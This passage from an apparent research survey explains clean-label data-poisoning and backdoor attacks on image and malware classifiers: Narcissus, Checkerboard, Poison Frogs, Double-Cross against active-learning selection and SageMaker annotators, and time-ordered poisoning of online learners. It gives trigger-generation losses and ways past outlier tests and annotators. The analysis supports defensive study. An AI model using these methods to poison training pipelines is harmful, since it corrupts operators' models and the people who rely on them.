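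Zeng and colleagues poisoned 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and reported a success rate of 97.36%. On a set of celebrity faces, three poisoned images were enough for 99.89%. The team strengthened the trigger threefold at test time. In the same experiments, two older triggers had success rates of 88% and 78% with 25 mislabelled images, but only 2.6% and 1.4% when the labels were left correct.

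Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, dispense with the stand-in model too. They look for the fixed pattern that stands out most against the ordinary variation between photographs. If $\Sigma$ records how the pixels of natural images vary together, the pattern should maximise

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

subject to a limit on how far it may change any pixel. Estimating $\Sigma$ would take a lot of data. Yang and colleagues instead assume only that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. Under that assumption the problem has an exact solution that they can write down directly, a *closed form*, and it is the alternating pattern that gives the paper its name. In the logistic model this is roughly like raising $t$: the push is $\eta(1-p)t$, so a stronger signal teaches more at the same confidence.

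The attacker can design the trigger without any data, but needs some target-class images to put it on. An advertiser already has harmless adverts it can use.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 95.72% of the time with 20 poisoned images and 74.41% of the time with one. Unpoisoned models assigned the target label to at most 5.2% of images carrying the pattern, so the poisoned models learned the association from the poisoned images. Yang and colleagues also reran the earlier attacks and got much poorer results than Zeng and colleagues had reported for their own attack.

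| Success rate on CIFAR-10 | Zeng and colleagues: 25 images, pixel changes up to 16 of 255 levels | Yang and colleagues: 20 images, pixel changes up to 10 of 255 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues' attack | 3.21% | 0.57% |
| Narcissus | 97.36% | 0.53% |
| Checkerboard | Not tested | 95.72% |

The second comparison uses a fainter trigger and doesn't strengthen it at test time, which may explain why Narcissus's success rate collapsed, though it still reached only 0.97% when the trigger was strengthened by half. Both comparisons also use far fewer images than the 75 to 300 that Turner and colleagues had used successfully. In each comparison, the researchers who proposed the winning attack also chose the conditions. A clean-label attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the trigger's strength.

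Percentages of the whole dataset can also mislead, because a small share of the dataset can be a large share of one class. On larger photographs in 100 classes, Checkerboard reached a success rate of 83.76% with 520 poisoned images and 59.23% with 460. The 520 images were 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class, and few outsiders could supply that much of a class. The attack was also weaker against some network designs. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 35.77% with 20 poisoned images against a small vision transformer trained from scratch.

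Turner, Zeng, Yang and their colleagues all put the poisoned images straight into a training set. They tested whether a model learns the trigger and assumed that a retraining loop would admit, select and label the images. Most of the networks started from random parameters, whereas a retraining loop often continues from a working model. Yang and colleagues tested that case on the larger photographs, using three networks pretrained on a broader image collection, and the attack's success rates were between 79% and 85%.

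### One chosen item instead of a trigger

Clean-label poisoning doesn't require a trigger. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that makes a model misclassify a single test item chosen in advance. For example, a retailer might want a company's spam filter to block one of a competitor's emails. He can't add a trigger to the competitor's email, but he can send the company his own messages for the filter to train on.

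The attack exploits the gap between what a picture looks like and how the network represents it. Let $g(x)$ be the list of numbers that the network computes from an image just before its final layer. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a dog, $x_{\text{base}}$, and looks for a nearby image that the network represents almost like the chosen picture of a fish, $x_{\text{chosen}}$:

$$\arg\min_x\; \|g(x) - g(x_{\text{chosen}})\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_{\text{base}}\|^2$$

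The second term keeps the image looking like the dog, so an annotator labels it *dog*. To fit that label, retraining shifts the boundary between the classes so that the image falls on the dog side, and the fish often ends up there too.

When the victim retrained only the final layer, one poisoned image was enough. Shafahi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,099 chosen images and succeeded every time, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2% on average. This setting favoured the attacker because the final layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit any single example. When the victim retrained the whole network, the lower layers adapted and moved the poisoned image back among the dogs, but the fish stayed where it was. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the chosen image blended in, and succeeded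 up to 60% of the time.

The attacker in these experiments knows the model's parameters. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) extended the approach to models the attacker cannot see, and *MetaPoison* (2020) extended it to networks trained from scratch. A backdoor would still be more useful to somebody with many forbidden adverts to publish, because an attacker who targets one chosen item has to start again for the next advert.

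### Harmless programs in malware feeds

Security companies often train malware detectors on files from the threat-intelligence platforms described earlier, where antivirus engines supply the labels. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that an attacker who submits poisoned files to these platforms therefore has to use a clean-label attack.

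The trigger here is a combination of feature values. The classifier judges a program by a list of properties, such as file size and number of sections, without running it. The main dataset uses 2,351 of these features. The attacker gives harmless programs a chosen combination of values, lets the engines label them harmless, and later gives his malware the same combination. To choose the values, Severi and colleagues used a method that estimates how far each feature pushes a classifier towards *harmless* or *malicious*. One strategy picks influential features and, as with the uncertain advert, gives each a value that is weak evidence either way, so that the poisoned examples can easily teach the classifier to associate it with harmless programs.

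When an attacker supplied 6,000 poisoned files, 1% of the training set, and could choose any eight features for the trigger, a classifier built from decision trees caught fewer than 3% of the triggered malicious programs that it had previously recognised. This attacker is unrealistically strong, because he can set features that nobody knows how to change in a working program. Severi and colleagues found 17 features that they could edit in ordinary Windows files. When the attacker could change only those and had no access to the victim's model, the classifier still caught about 55%. When he also had only a fifth of the training data and used a less conspicuous trigger, the catch rate fell by about 11% with 1% poison and by about 40% with 4%.

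The researchers also checked the labels. Every harmless program they managed to modify kept its harmless verdict when run in a test environment, and two commercial antivirus products raised no new alarms. Malware was harder to modify and kept its malicious function in only 61% to 66% of cases.

This is the best evidence that the mechanism works outside images, and the way the files were labelled is close to one that companies use. But the researchers poisoned a research dataset of 600,000 files rather than submitting files to a live feed. Commercial training sets, they say, contain tens or hundreds of millions of files, so poisoning 1% of one would take at least 100,000 submissions. Their attacker also has to know which features the victim's classifier uses.

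### When the model labels its own data

In some retraining loops, no one labels most of the data. In the semi-supervised training that Carlini studied, the model predicts labels for the unlabelled examples and is then trained on those predictions. An attacker can lead such a model step by step to a wrong prediction.

Suppose he wants one particular forbidden advert to pass. If he just adds it to the unlabelled data, the model will probably guess *forbidden* and learn nothing wrong. So he also adds a chain of blends between it and an acceptable advert that already has a label:

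$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{acceptable}} + \alpha\,x_{\text{forbidden}}$$

Here $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 along the chain. The model correctly labels the first image *acceptable*. The next image is almost identical, so the model gives it the same label and, once it is confident enough, trains on that label as if a person had assigned it. This makes the model more confident about the image after that, and eventually it labels the forbidden advert at the end of the chain *acceptable* too.

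In Carlini's experiments with image classifiers, poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data was often enough to make a chosen image receive a chosen wrong label. He compares this with clean-label attacks on ordinary training, which poison 1% of the labelled data for the same purpose. More accurate training methods were easier to poison, so better methods alone are unlikely to remove the problem.

The attack targets one input, and Carlini explicitly leaves backdoors aside. It is also not clean-label poisoning in the strict sense, because an honest annotator would reject the labels towards the end of the chain. The attack works because nobody checks those labels. It also depends on the model's guesses changing during training. In the Google system described earlier, a separate teacher model labels the student's data, so a chain of this kind should not spread in the same way unless the teacher also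 trains on its own guesses.

### Harmless to a person, a scanner and a statistical test

Researchers often describe clean-label poison as benign-looking, but how benign it must look depends on who or what checks it. A person labelling images compares the content with the guidelines, so the trigger doesn't have to be invisible for the label to be correct. The black-and-white corner pattern in Turner and colleagues' first experiments is plainly visible, but "bird" is still the correct label for a photo of a bird with that pattern in the corner. Invisibility matters if the annotator can report something odd, or if the same odd pattern keeps appearing in the queue.

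Most of these papers use a limit on how far any pixel may change, commonly 16 of 255 brightness levels, as a proxy for human perception. Turner and colleagues looked at some of their altered images and found that the labels fitted. That is weaker evidence than a test on annotators who don't know about the attack, such as the one Double-Cross reports.

When an antivirus scanner does the labelling, changes to a program don't have to be faint. Severi and colleagues could alter a program's features substantially, as long as it still ran and did nothing malicious. The scanner correctly labelled the poisoned programs harmless.

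A statistical test looks for unusual items, regardless of their meaning. Severi and colleagues applied a test for rare data points to the 32 most important features. It removed all 6,000 poisoned files of their most effective attack, along with about 11,500 honest ones. They had also designed a trigger to blend in, using feature values that often occur together in real harmless software. The test found only 204 of the 6,000 files poisoned with that trigger. When the attacker could change only 17 features, the blended trigger got about 17% of the malware past the decision-tree classifier, compared with 44% for the conspicuous one. Blending in did not always weaken the attack this much, since the blended trigger also worked very well against a neural network when the attacker could change any feature.

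A model can predict the wrong label for an item that passes the first two checks. Before any poisoning, Severi and colleagues' neural network often classified almost all harmless programs with the more conspicuous triggers as malicious. An operator who compared the antivirus verdicts with the old model's predictions would see the mismatch. But by the logistic arithmetic, a model learns most from examples whose labels differ from its predictions, so an operator who wants a better classifier has good reason to keep them. Turner and colleagues' altered images pose the same problem. They would probably rank high in a check that sorts images by loss, but a person who then inspected them would find birds labelled *bird*.

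## Getting poisoned examples selected and labelled: the Double-Cross attack

Most of the clean-label experiments above leave out the operator's selection rule, which discards many uploads under active learning. In the Double-Cross attack, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues design the trigger to get poisoned examples selected without alerting the annotators.

### Margin sampling

The loop in their experiments uses margin sampling. For each new item, the system takes the model's highest confidence and subtracts the second-highest:

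$$\text{margin}(x) = \text{conf}_{\text{highest}}(x) - \text{conf}_{\text{second}}(x)$$

Suppose the advert classifier has several labels instead of two. It gives one advert a confidence of 0.48 for *acceptable* and 0.40 for *gambling*, so the margin is 0.08. Another advert has top confidences of 0.95 and 0.02, so its margin is 0.93. With a threshold of 0.3, which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues used in their retraining experiments, the loop sends the first advert to annotators and drops the second.

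The system can't check whether a prediction is right, because nobody has labelled the item yet. If the classifier is 95% confident that a forbidden advert is acceptable, margin sampling drops that advert too, although a correct label for it would be very useful.

Two other common rules also use only the confidences. *Least confidence* picks the items whose highest confidence is lowest. *Entropy sampling* looks at all the labels and picks the items whose confidences are spread most evenly, as measured by

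$$H(x) = -\sum_i \text{conf}_i(x) \ln \text{conf}_i(x)$$

With two labels, all three rules rank items in the same order. With more labels they can disagree, as these two made-up adverts show:

| Confidences for five labels | Margin | Highest confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.40, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 1.11 |
| 0.40, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.50 |

Margin sampling picks the advert in the top row because the model gives its two most likely labels almost equal probability. The other rules pick the advert below it. An attacker who knows that the loop uses margin sampling therefore only has to make the top two labels almost equally likely, whereas high entropy requires spreading the probability across many labels.

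Whether a poisoned upload gets labelled also depends on whether uploads compete with each other. In the stream-based loop that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested, they don't. If 1,000 adverts have margins below 0.3, annotators get all 1,000. A *pool-based* loop stores the uploads and sends annotators only the most uncertain ones, say 500. A poisoned advert with a margin of 0.08 would not be sent if 500 honest ones had smaller margins.

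### Why an ordinary trigger fails

Many backdoor experiments use a small white square as the trigger. An attacker might put one in the corner of a garden chair advert that the classifier labels with 97% confidence. The square hardly hides the chair, so the confidence might fall only to 95%. With two labels, the margin is still 0.90, so the loop drops the advert. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues make the same point about a picture of a cat with a square in the corner.

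Zhi and colleagues have since measured how rarely images with such a trigger can be selected. They tested the attack by Turner and colleagues, which alters the image and adds a corner pattern, under margin, entropy and least-confidence sampling. They even made the poisoned images from the target-class images that the model was least sure about. With poison at 1% of the incoming data, none of the three rules selected a single poisoned image in the first round on pictures of clothing or of house numbers. Random selection would have taken about 1% of the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10 the rules selected between 3% and 4% of them, which is better than chance but still very few.

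Turner and colleagues alter their images to make them hard to classify, but a loop that selects by uncertainty can still ignore them. This is probably because the alterations raise the loss as far as possible, which can leave the model confident in a wrong label. The model would learn a lot from such an image, but the loop doesn't select it because its margin is large.

In Double-Cross, the trigger itself makes the model's predictions uncertain, so the attacker can put it on adverts that any annotator would approve. Adverts with borderline content could also produce uncertain predictions, but annotators might mark some of them *forbidden*. The model would then learn to associate the trigger with *forbidden*, the opposite of what the attacker wants.

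### A generator with two goals

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues produce the trigger with a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into a pattern of pixels. The attacker trains it roughly as follows:

1. The generator produces a candidate trigger.
2. The attacker measures its size. A trigger that is too strong or too weak gets a penalty, and he doesn't test it any further.
3. He adds any remaining trigger to an image of the target class, pixel by pixel, and sends the result to the victim's model as an ordinary query.
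4. He works out from the answer how unsure the model is.
5. After a batch of candidates, he adjusts the generator to lower the total loss.

The generator receives only random numbers, not the image, which matters because the finished trigger has to work on any image. A pattern fitted to one picture of a mountain might do nothing on another.

The size of a trigger $T$ is the square root of its summed squared pixel changes:

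$$\|T\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k T_k^2}$$

The upper limit is for stealth. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found that they also needed a lower limit, because otherwise the generator could meet the stealth requirement by shrinking the trigger to nothing. The attacker can choose both limits by looking at sample images, without querying the model.

For the other part of the loss, the grey-box attacker sees the confidences and uses the margin itself as a score:

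$$s_{\text{grey}} = \text{margin}(x + T)$$

A lower score means a higher chance of selection. The black-box attacker sees only the label, so he penalises every correct answer:

$$s_{\text{black}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model gives } x+T \text{ the target label} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This uses a wrong answer as a rough sign of uncertainty. If the correct label is *acceptable*, an advert scored 0.52 for *acceptable* and 0.48 for *forbidden* counts as correct, and one scored 0.48 and 0.52 counts as wrong, but both have a margin of 0.04. The advert doesn't have to still be misclassified when the attacker submits it, as long as its margin is below the threshold.

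The score is cruder than the margin. It doesn't distinguish 0.52 from 0.97, and it gives the full score to an image that the model misclassifies with high confidence, even though the loop would drop that image. But the attacker doesn't need to know the selection rule, because margin, entropy and least-confidence sampling all tend to select items near a tie. A yes-or-no answer gives the generator much less information to train on, so Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues adapted other researchers' method for making adversarial examples with a limited number of queries.

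### Why one part is a sum and the other an average

The total loss for a batch is

$$L = \sum_{i \in \text{bad size}} m(T_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{j \in \text{good size}} s(x_j + T_j)$$

where $m$ is the size penalty, $n$ is the number of triggers of acceptable size, and $\lambda$ is a constant that sets the balance between the two parts. Each trigger contributes to one part only.

If one trigger in a batch of 100 is too strong and gets a penalty of 8, the sum adds the full 8 to the loss, so training changes the generator a lot to prevent such triggers. An average would have added 0.08. If all 100 triggers are faint enough, but 99 of the images have a margin of 0.10 and one has 0.90, the average margin is 0.108. That is hardly worse than a margin of 0.10 for every image, so training doesn't push the generator to fix the one failure.

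The loss therefore reflects the attacker's priorities: he can replace a dropped advert but can't risk a visible trigger.

The two goals conflict because a stronger pattern confuses the model more but is easier to see. In the grey-box version, the generator produced a trigger that was both fainter and more successful than random noise. The black-box generator gave up some success to keep the pattern faint. Random noise of comparable faintness succeeded about 60% of the time, so part of the attack's strength comes from repeating a pattern, even a random one, on uncertain images. The generator improves on that.

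### The cost in queries

The limit of about 520,000 queries is the least realistic feature of the attack. Using all of them at one query per second would take six days, during which the operator would have to leave the model unchanged and ignore the traffic. This may be conceivable for a public service that classifies pictures on request. But on an advert platform where the only way to query the model is to upload an advert, the attacker would have to upload about half a million adverts before starting the poisoning.

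The figure is an upper bound because candidates of the wrong size, which are common early in training, never reach the model. When Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues stopped training the black-box generator early, the victim could still learn the resulting triggers, but they were easier to see. Some generators produced faint triggers after few queries, though this depended heavily on the random starting point. So a limit on queries would probably not block the attack, but it would make the attacker rely more on inattentive annotators.

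### One pattern, made stronger later

The victim learns the backdoor through the clean-label method already described, in which every submitted image of the target class carries the same trigger. No term in the generator's loss trains for this. The selection rule helps, because the victim learns the trigger best from the uncertain images that the rule picks.

When he uses the backdoor, the attacker multiplies the trigger by a constant to make it brighter, as in some of the earlier clean-label attacks. The two-feature model shows why this helps. The trigger contributes $w_t\,t$ to the total, and a forbidden advert with $c = -0.9$ starts at $-3.6$. Suppose retraining has raised $w_t$ to only 1.5. With the trigger at its training strength, the total is

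$$-3.6 + 1.5 \times 1 = -2.1$$

and the model's confidence that the advert is acceptable is 0.11. At three times the strength it is

$$-3.6 + 1.5 \times 3 = 0.9$$

and the confidence rises to 0.71, so the advert passes. The attacker can therefore use a backdoor that the model has only half learned.

In practice, an attacker can strengthen the trigger only so far. A forbidden advert is meant for the public, and viewers may notice a coarse pattern on it or report it for its content. For the smaller datasets, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues kept the strengthened trigger, on average, below 16% of the clean image's size.

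### Results in an emulated loop

The main experiments used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and ResNet50, a standard image classifier that labels 76% of its test images correctly. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked 12 randomly chosen classes. The model gave triggered images the target label more than 90% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary images did not fall.

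The poisoned images made up less than 0.1% of the training data. In one setting, where the target class was "Rottweiler", 778 of the 1.2 million images in that round of training were triggered images that had got through selection and labelling. An average ImageNet class has only about 1,280 images, so the attacker added more than half as many images to the target class as it would normally contain. In the advert example, an attacker could easily supply a few hundred more examples of the target class, *acceptable*, because most adverts are acceptable. But the experiment can't show whether a few hundred would be enough to affect a class with millions of honest examples.

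Using fewer images lowered the success rate, though it was still fairly high with 512. The success rate was higher when the researchers submitted 256 images in each of two consecutive rounds than when they submitted 512 in one. They attribute this to the extra training, which gives the model more chances to memorise the trigger. In another test, with a different dog breed, a trigger that was too weak to work well at first reached a high success rate after more rounds. Each comparison used only one target class, so the results support the idea that an attacker can benefit from waiting several rounds, but they don't show exactly how to divide the images.

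The attacker had one disadvantage in these tests compared with ordinary clean-label experiments. The loop discarded each triggered image after one pass, whereas a network with a fixed dataset trains on every poisoned image many times.

The black-box attack was much weaker on smaller pictures:

| Dataset | Average success rate over ten target classes | Standard deviation | Average triggered images per round |
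|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.67% | 12.06% | 28, with 5,000 images in the class |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 48.14% | 8.02% | 283, with about 7,300 images in the class |

Reaching these figures took 50 rounds of retraining, which would be almost a year if the operator retrained weekly. For the CIFAR-10 class "airplane", where the success rate was 84.94%, the victim trained on a total of 1,760 triggered images. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest that faint triggers are harder to make for small, low-resolution images. They tuned the generator's settings on one class, cats, and reused them for every other class in both datasets, so a more careful attacker might do better.

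The size of the victim's network had no consistent effect on the attack's success rate. On CIFAR-10, the rate ranged from 64% to 82% across four networks of 20 to 56 layers, and the largest network had the second-highest rate.

A "round" in this emulated loop is one pass through the training data, not a month of real uploads. The team that designed the attack also chose the selection rule, the threshold and the retraining schedule. Training the victim model to resist small perturbations weakened the attack but did not stop it.

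### The test on SageMaker

To find out what human annotators would do, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues used Amazon's data-labelling service, SageMaker, with paid workers from the Mechanical Turk marketplace. In June 2020 they set up their own ResNet50 classifier there, using the platform's default selection code where possible, and submitted images to it. Their university's ethics board had approved the experiment, which didn't affect any other customer's model.

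The researchers prepared two sets of 500 images, one for the grey-box trigger and one for the black-box trigger. Each set contained 100 images from each of five classes. In the three target classes (recreational vehicles, Rottweilers and crayfish), 35 of the 100 images carried a trigger. The other two classes, hummingbirds and great grey owls, had no triggers. Workers saw one image at a time and chose one of the five classes or "unsure". The researchers followed SageMaker's labelling guidelines, which include no warning about manipulated images. Three workers labelled each image, and the researchers collected all 3,000 labels in less than an hour.

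Annotators gave 98.1% of the triggered images the label the attacker wanted and labelled 99.1% of the clean images correctly. The difference is minor, since there were only 210 triggered images and four of them failed. All four showed crayfish, and annotators marked them "unsure" rather than assigning a wrong class. Three of the four had the black-box trigger.

This is good evidence that ordinary workers will label such images correctly, but the task was easy. A person can ignore a lot of visual noise when telling an owl from a crayfish, whereas applying an advertising policy takes closer inspection and finer judgement. The workers also had no button for reporting that an image looked strange, so we can't tell from their answers how many of them noticed the pattern.

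All the triggered images passed SageMaker's selection, but this does not show what share of an attacker's uploads would pass. SageMaker's default threshold was a margin of 0.5, and the researchers submitted images that had already met their own stricter threshold of 0.3. For the same classifier, any image that meets the stricter threshold also meets the default. The test does confirm that a commercial service used margin sampling with a permissive default threshold.

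The researchers also did not retrain the SageMaker model on the labels and then test the backdoor. They had already shown in the emulated loop that images like these change the classifier, and the annotators' answers suggest that the labels would rarely be an obstacle. It is reasonable to combine these results, but the researchers never ran the whole attack, from upload to misclassification, on a live service.

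SageMaker also differed from the textbook loop by keeping the images that the model was sure about. It labelled them with the model's own predictions and added them to the next round of training. An advert with an ordinary white square would therefore still reach the training set, with the correct label and without any human seeing it. The model would learn the trigger only weakly from that image, because it is already confident about the label. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this route by designing a trigger that makes the model confident in the target label, but they didn't test the idea. Carlini's chain of blended images exploits a similar weakness in models that label their own data.

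### What happens to selection once the model has learned

A working backdoor also makes the attacker's later uploads less likely to be selected, because the model's confidence about harmless adverts carrying the trigger rises as it associates the trigger more strongly with *acceptable*.

The two-feature model gives a rough size for this effect. The uncertain advert with $c = 0.05$ started with a confidence of 0.55 for *acceptable* and a margin of 0.10. Once $w_t$ has risen to 1.5, the confidence is 0.85 and the margin 0.69, so a loop with a threshold of 0.3 would drop the advert. It would begin to drop it when $w_t$ reached about 0.4, well below the 3.6 that the attacker needs if he uses the trigger at its original strength.

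The problem doesn't arise until the next version if the loop selects a whole month of uploads with the old model before retraining. The attacker can train a new generator against that version, if he can make enough queries, or strengthen the trigger when he uses it. On CIFAR-10, an average of 28 triggered images per round were still selected over 50 rounds, which suggests that selection doesn't stop completely in a deep network.

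Zhi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own attack, where the uncertainty rules selected nearly all of their poisoned picks in the first of ten rounds. Over the nine later rounds, the share of poisoned images selected rose by less than 2.9 percentage points on average. They suggest that the first retraining changes the model enough that it is no longer uncertain about the remaining poisoned images. An attacker who prepares all the images in advance should therefore try to get them selected in the first round.

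### Changing the image instead of the trigger

Zhi and colleagues use a fixed trigger and search for images to put it on. They make variants of a target-class image through small changes such as noise, blur or a shift in brightness, add the trigger to each, and keep the one with the highest entropy. They then remove the trigger from that image and repeat the process up to 15 times.

Their loop is pool-based. It takes a model that already works and adapts it to pictures that the model gets wrong, which the researchers made by distorting ordinary test images. In each round it selects 1% of the pool. The following results are for CIFAR-10, with poison at 0.5% of the pool and a faint wave pattern as the trigger:

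| Selection rule | Poisoned images selected, before the search | Poisoned images selected, after the search | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 48.2% |

When the researchers forced the loop to take every poisoned image in the first round, the success rate was 46.0%. The search therefore removed nearly all of the obstacle that entropy and least-confidence sampling presented. The comparison favours margin sampling, which looks much safer, because the search maximises entropy and doesn't target the margin. As the five-label example showed, an image can have high entropy even when one label is clearly the most probable. An attacker who minimised the margin directly, as Double-Cross does, might do a good deal better.

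The highest success rate in the study, 94%, came from house numbers with 1% poison. Random selection gave about 84% in the same experiment, so the attack would have worked without trying to influence selection. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that influencing selection matters, because the success rate under random selection was low there.

This attacker reads the model's parameters and must also see other people's uploads, because he ranks the incoming pool by uncertainty to find suitable images. When Zhi and colleagues had him work with a different model instead, the share of poisoned images selected and the attack's success rate fell to about the level of random selection. This happened even when the other model differed only in its random starting parameters, and combining several models didn't help.

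That result limits what an attacker can do with a stand-in model. Several of the clean-label attacks described earlier successfully used stand-ins to design poison that a victim would learn from. Apparently two models can learn features similar enough for this to work, yet make uncertain predictions on different images. An attacker who wants to influence selection would then have to query the real model, as Double-Cross does, which is why the number of queries it needs matters so much.

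Double-Cross attacked active learning through its selection rule four years before Zhi and colleagues, who present their method as the first to do so. Double-Cross also worked with less access than their method.

### Attacks that make the model worse

The idea of exploiting the selection rule is older than either attack. In *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014), Miller and colleagues discussed how an attacker could get a learner to select useless or harmful examples. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) reports that Miller and colleagues poisoned linear classifiers with examples that were likely to be selected and that lowered accuracy. Such an attack also wastes the operator's money, since annotators spend time on worthless examples. It has no trigger and doesn't aim for a particular wrong answer.

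Müller and Böttinger developed a version for neural networks that almost completely controls which examples are selected. It applies to active transfer learning, in which an operator with little data takes a large network someone else has trained, keeps it fixed, and trains only a small classifier on its output. The large network serves as a feature extractor, converting each image into a list of numbers that is the small classifier's only input.

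The attacker alters images from all the classes so that they share the same list of features, $\mu$. The method is much the same as that of Shafahi and colleagues, who gave a picture of a dog nearly the same internal representation as a fish. In practice $\mu$ is a list of zeros, which is very unusual for an honest image, so the classifier's predictions are uncertain from the start. Annotators see a bird, a horse and a dog and label them correctly, but the small classifier receives three identical inputs with three different labels. It can't learn to tell them apart, so its predictions stay uncertain for every further image of this kind, and the loop keeps selecting them.

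In one test, the loop selected 500 images from a set of photographs containing 500 poisoned images and about eight times as many honest ones. All 500 it selected were poisoned. Accuracy was 34.7%, compared with 86.2% without the attack. When the small classifier had two layers instead of one, the loop still selected 86% of the poisoned images, but accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 70.0%. On recordings of spoken commands, the attack was about equally effective at getting poisoned examples selected with both designs.

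This attacker doesn't query the victim or know which selection rule it uses. He only needs to know the extractor, and operators often use one that anyone can download. This is consistent with the failure of stand-in models in Zhi and colleagues' study, because here the attacker has an exact copy of the part of the model he needs. But the attack fails completely if the operator trains the extractor along with the classifier. Müller and Böttinger point out that training both requires more labelled data than such an operator has at the start. A large advertising platform would have less difficulty.

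The attack doesn't carry over easily to backdoors. It keeps the model unsure by giving identical features contradictory labels, whereas a backdoor needs all the poisoned examples to have the same label. If every image with features $\mu$ were *acceptable*, the classifier would quickly learn that rule, become confident and stop selecting those images. The attacker would then have a backdoor, provided the loop had already selected enough examples. Müller and Böttinger did not test this variant.

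### Poisoning before or after selection

*Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025) also helps show how much the selection rule hinders an attacker. It compares an attacker who poisons items before the loop makes its selection with one who alters items already selected. Poisoning after selection consistently gave higher success rates, even with little poison. But Mendez notes that real attackers seldom control the selected items. In an advert system, an attacker would need a foothold inside the system to replace an image between selection and training.

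Even this privileged attacker had trouble with clean labels. He could add the trigger only to selected items that truly belonged to the target class, and in some rounds the loop had selected few of them. His success depended heavily on how many of these items he got per round. An ordinary advertiser doesn't have this problem, because he supplies his own examples of the target class.

The thesis also covers spreading the trigger over time, either by planting a different piece of it in each round or by starting with a faint trigger and gradually strengthening it. Whole-image triggers worked best overall, but Mendez considers both alternatives promising because they expose less of the pattern to inspection at any one time. Attacks on handwritten digits had the highest success rates, above 95% with 1% poison. CIFAR-10 was harder to attack, as were ResNet classifiers, the type Double-Cross used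 for its main results.

Operators may also change the selection rule for reasons unrelated to security. *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026) recommends spending half of the labelling budget on items the model is unsure about and half on items it is confident about, because this improves accuracy. It also acknowledges that active learning may be vulnerable to poisoning. Under such a rule, the garden-chair advert with a plain white square would have some chance of reaching an annotator as one of the confident items. An example with a Double-Cross trigger would still compete to be chosen as an uncertain item, but there would be half as many places for those.

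## Choosing when to poison a stream: online attacks as control problems

Active learning determines whether an upload reaches training. In online learning, an attacker also has to consider where in the stream his items appear.

A very small learner shows why the order matters. Suppose it estimates an average by moving part of the way towards each new number $z_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_t + \eta\, z_t$$

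With $\eta = 0.5$ and a starting estimate of 0, the numbers 1 and then 0 move the estimate to 0.5 and then to 0.25. In the opposite order, they leave it at 0.5. The later number counts for more because each update halves the weight of the numbers before it.

### How one item affects later models

Wang and Chaudhuri work this out for a linear classifier such as the logistic model described earlier. The update is

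$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\big(\nabla L(\theta_t; x_t, y_t) + \lambda\,\theta_t\big)$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ may change over time. The term $\lambda\theta_t$ comes from a regulariser, a penalty on large weights that moves every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

Suppose an attacker makes a small change to item $x_i$. This changes the next model, $\theta_{i+1}$, which changes the one after it, and so on up to the final model $\theta_T$. By the chain rule, the total effect is a product:

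$$\frac{\partial \theta_T}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial \theta_T}{\partial \theta_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial \theta_{i+2}}{\partial \theta_{i+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta_{i+1}}{\partial x_i}$$

The last factor is the item's direct effect, which is proportional to the learning rate $\eta_i$ at the time it arrives. Each of the others is a matrix that describes how one update passes on an earlier change. For the logistic model it is

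$$\frac{\partial \theta_{s+1}}{\partial \theta_s} = (1-\lambda\eta_s)\,I - \eta_s\, p_s(1-p_s)\, x_s x_s^\top$$

where $p_s$ is the model's confidence in the right label for item $s$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. (Wang and Chaudhuri's appendix has $2\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$, but the regulariser they state gives $\lambda$.) The first term shrinks the earlier change equally in every direction. The second shrinks it further, but only along the features that item $s$ contains.

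If a single number $c$ stands for both kinds of shrinkage, the influence of item $i$ on the final model is roughly

$$\eta_i \prod_{s=i+1}^{T-1} (1 - c\,\eta_s)$$

With a constant learning rate, every item starts with the same influence, which fades as training continues, so older items have less left. If the rate falls quickly, early items move the model a lot, and later items move it too little to undo those changes.

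The table uses this formula to calculate the first item's influence divided by the last item's in a stream of 400 items, with the settings Wang and Chaudhuri used for most of their datasets. The regulariser alone gives $c = 0.4$, while $c = 2$ is a made-up value for the case where later items partly overwrite the change.

| Learning rate | Regulariser only ($c = 0.4$) | Later items overwrite ($c = 2$) |
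|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Slow decay, $0.1/\sqrt{t}$ | 4.4 | 0.01 |
| Fast decay, $0.25/t$ | 228 | 23 |

Fast decay favours early items in both columns, and a constant rate favours late ones. Under slow decay, whether early or late items are favoured depends on how much the later data overwrites.

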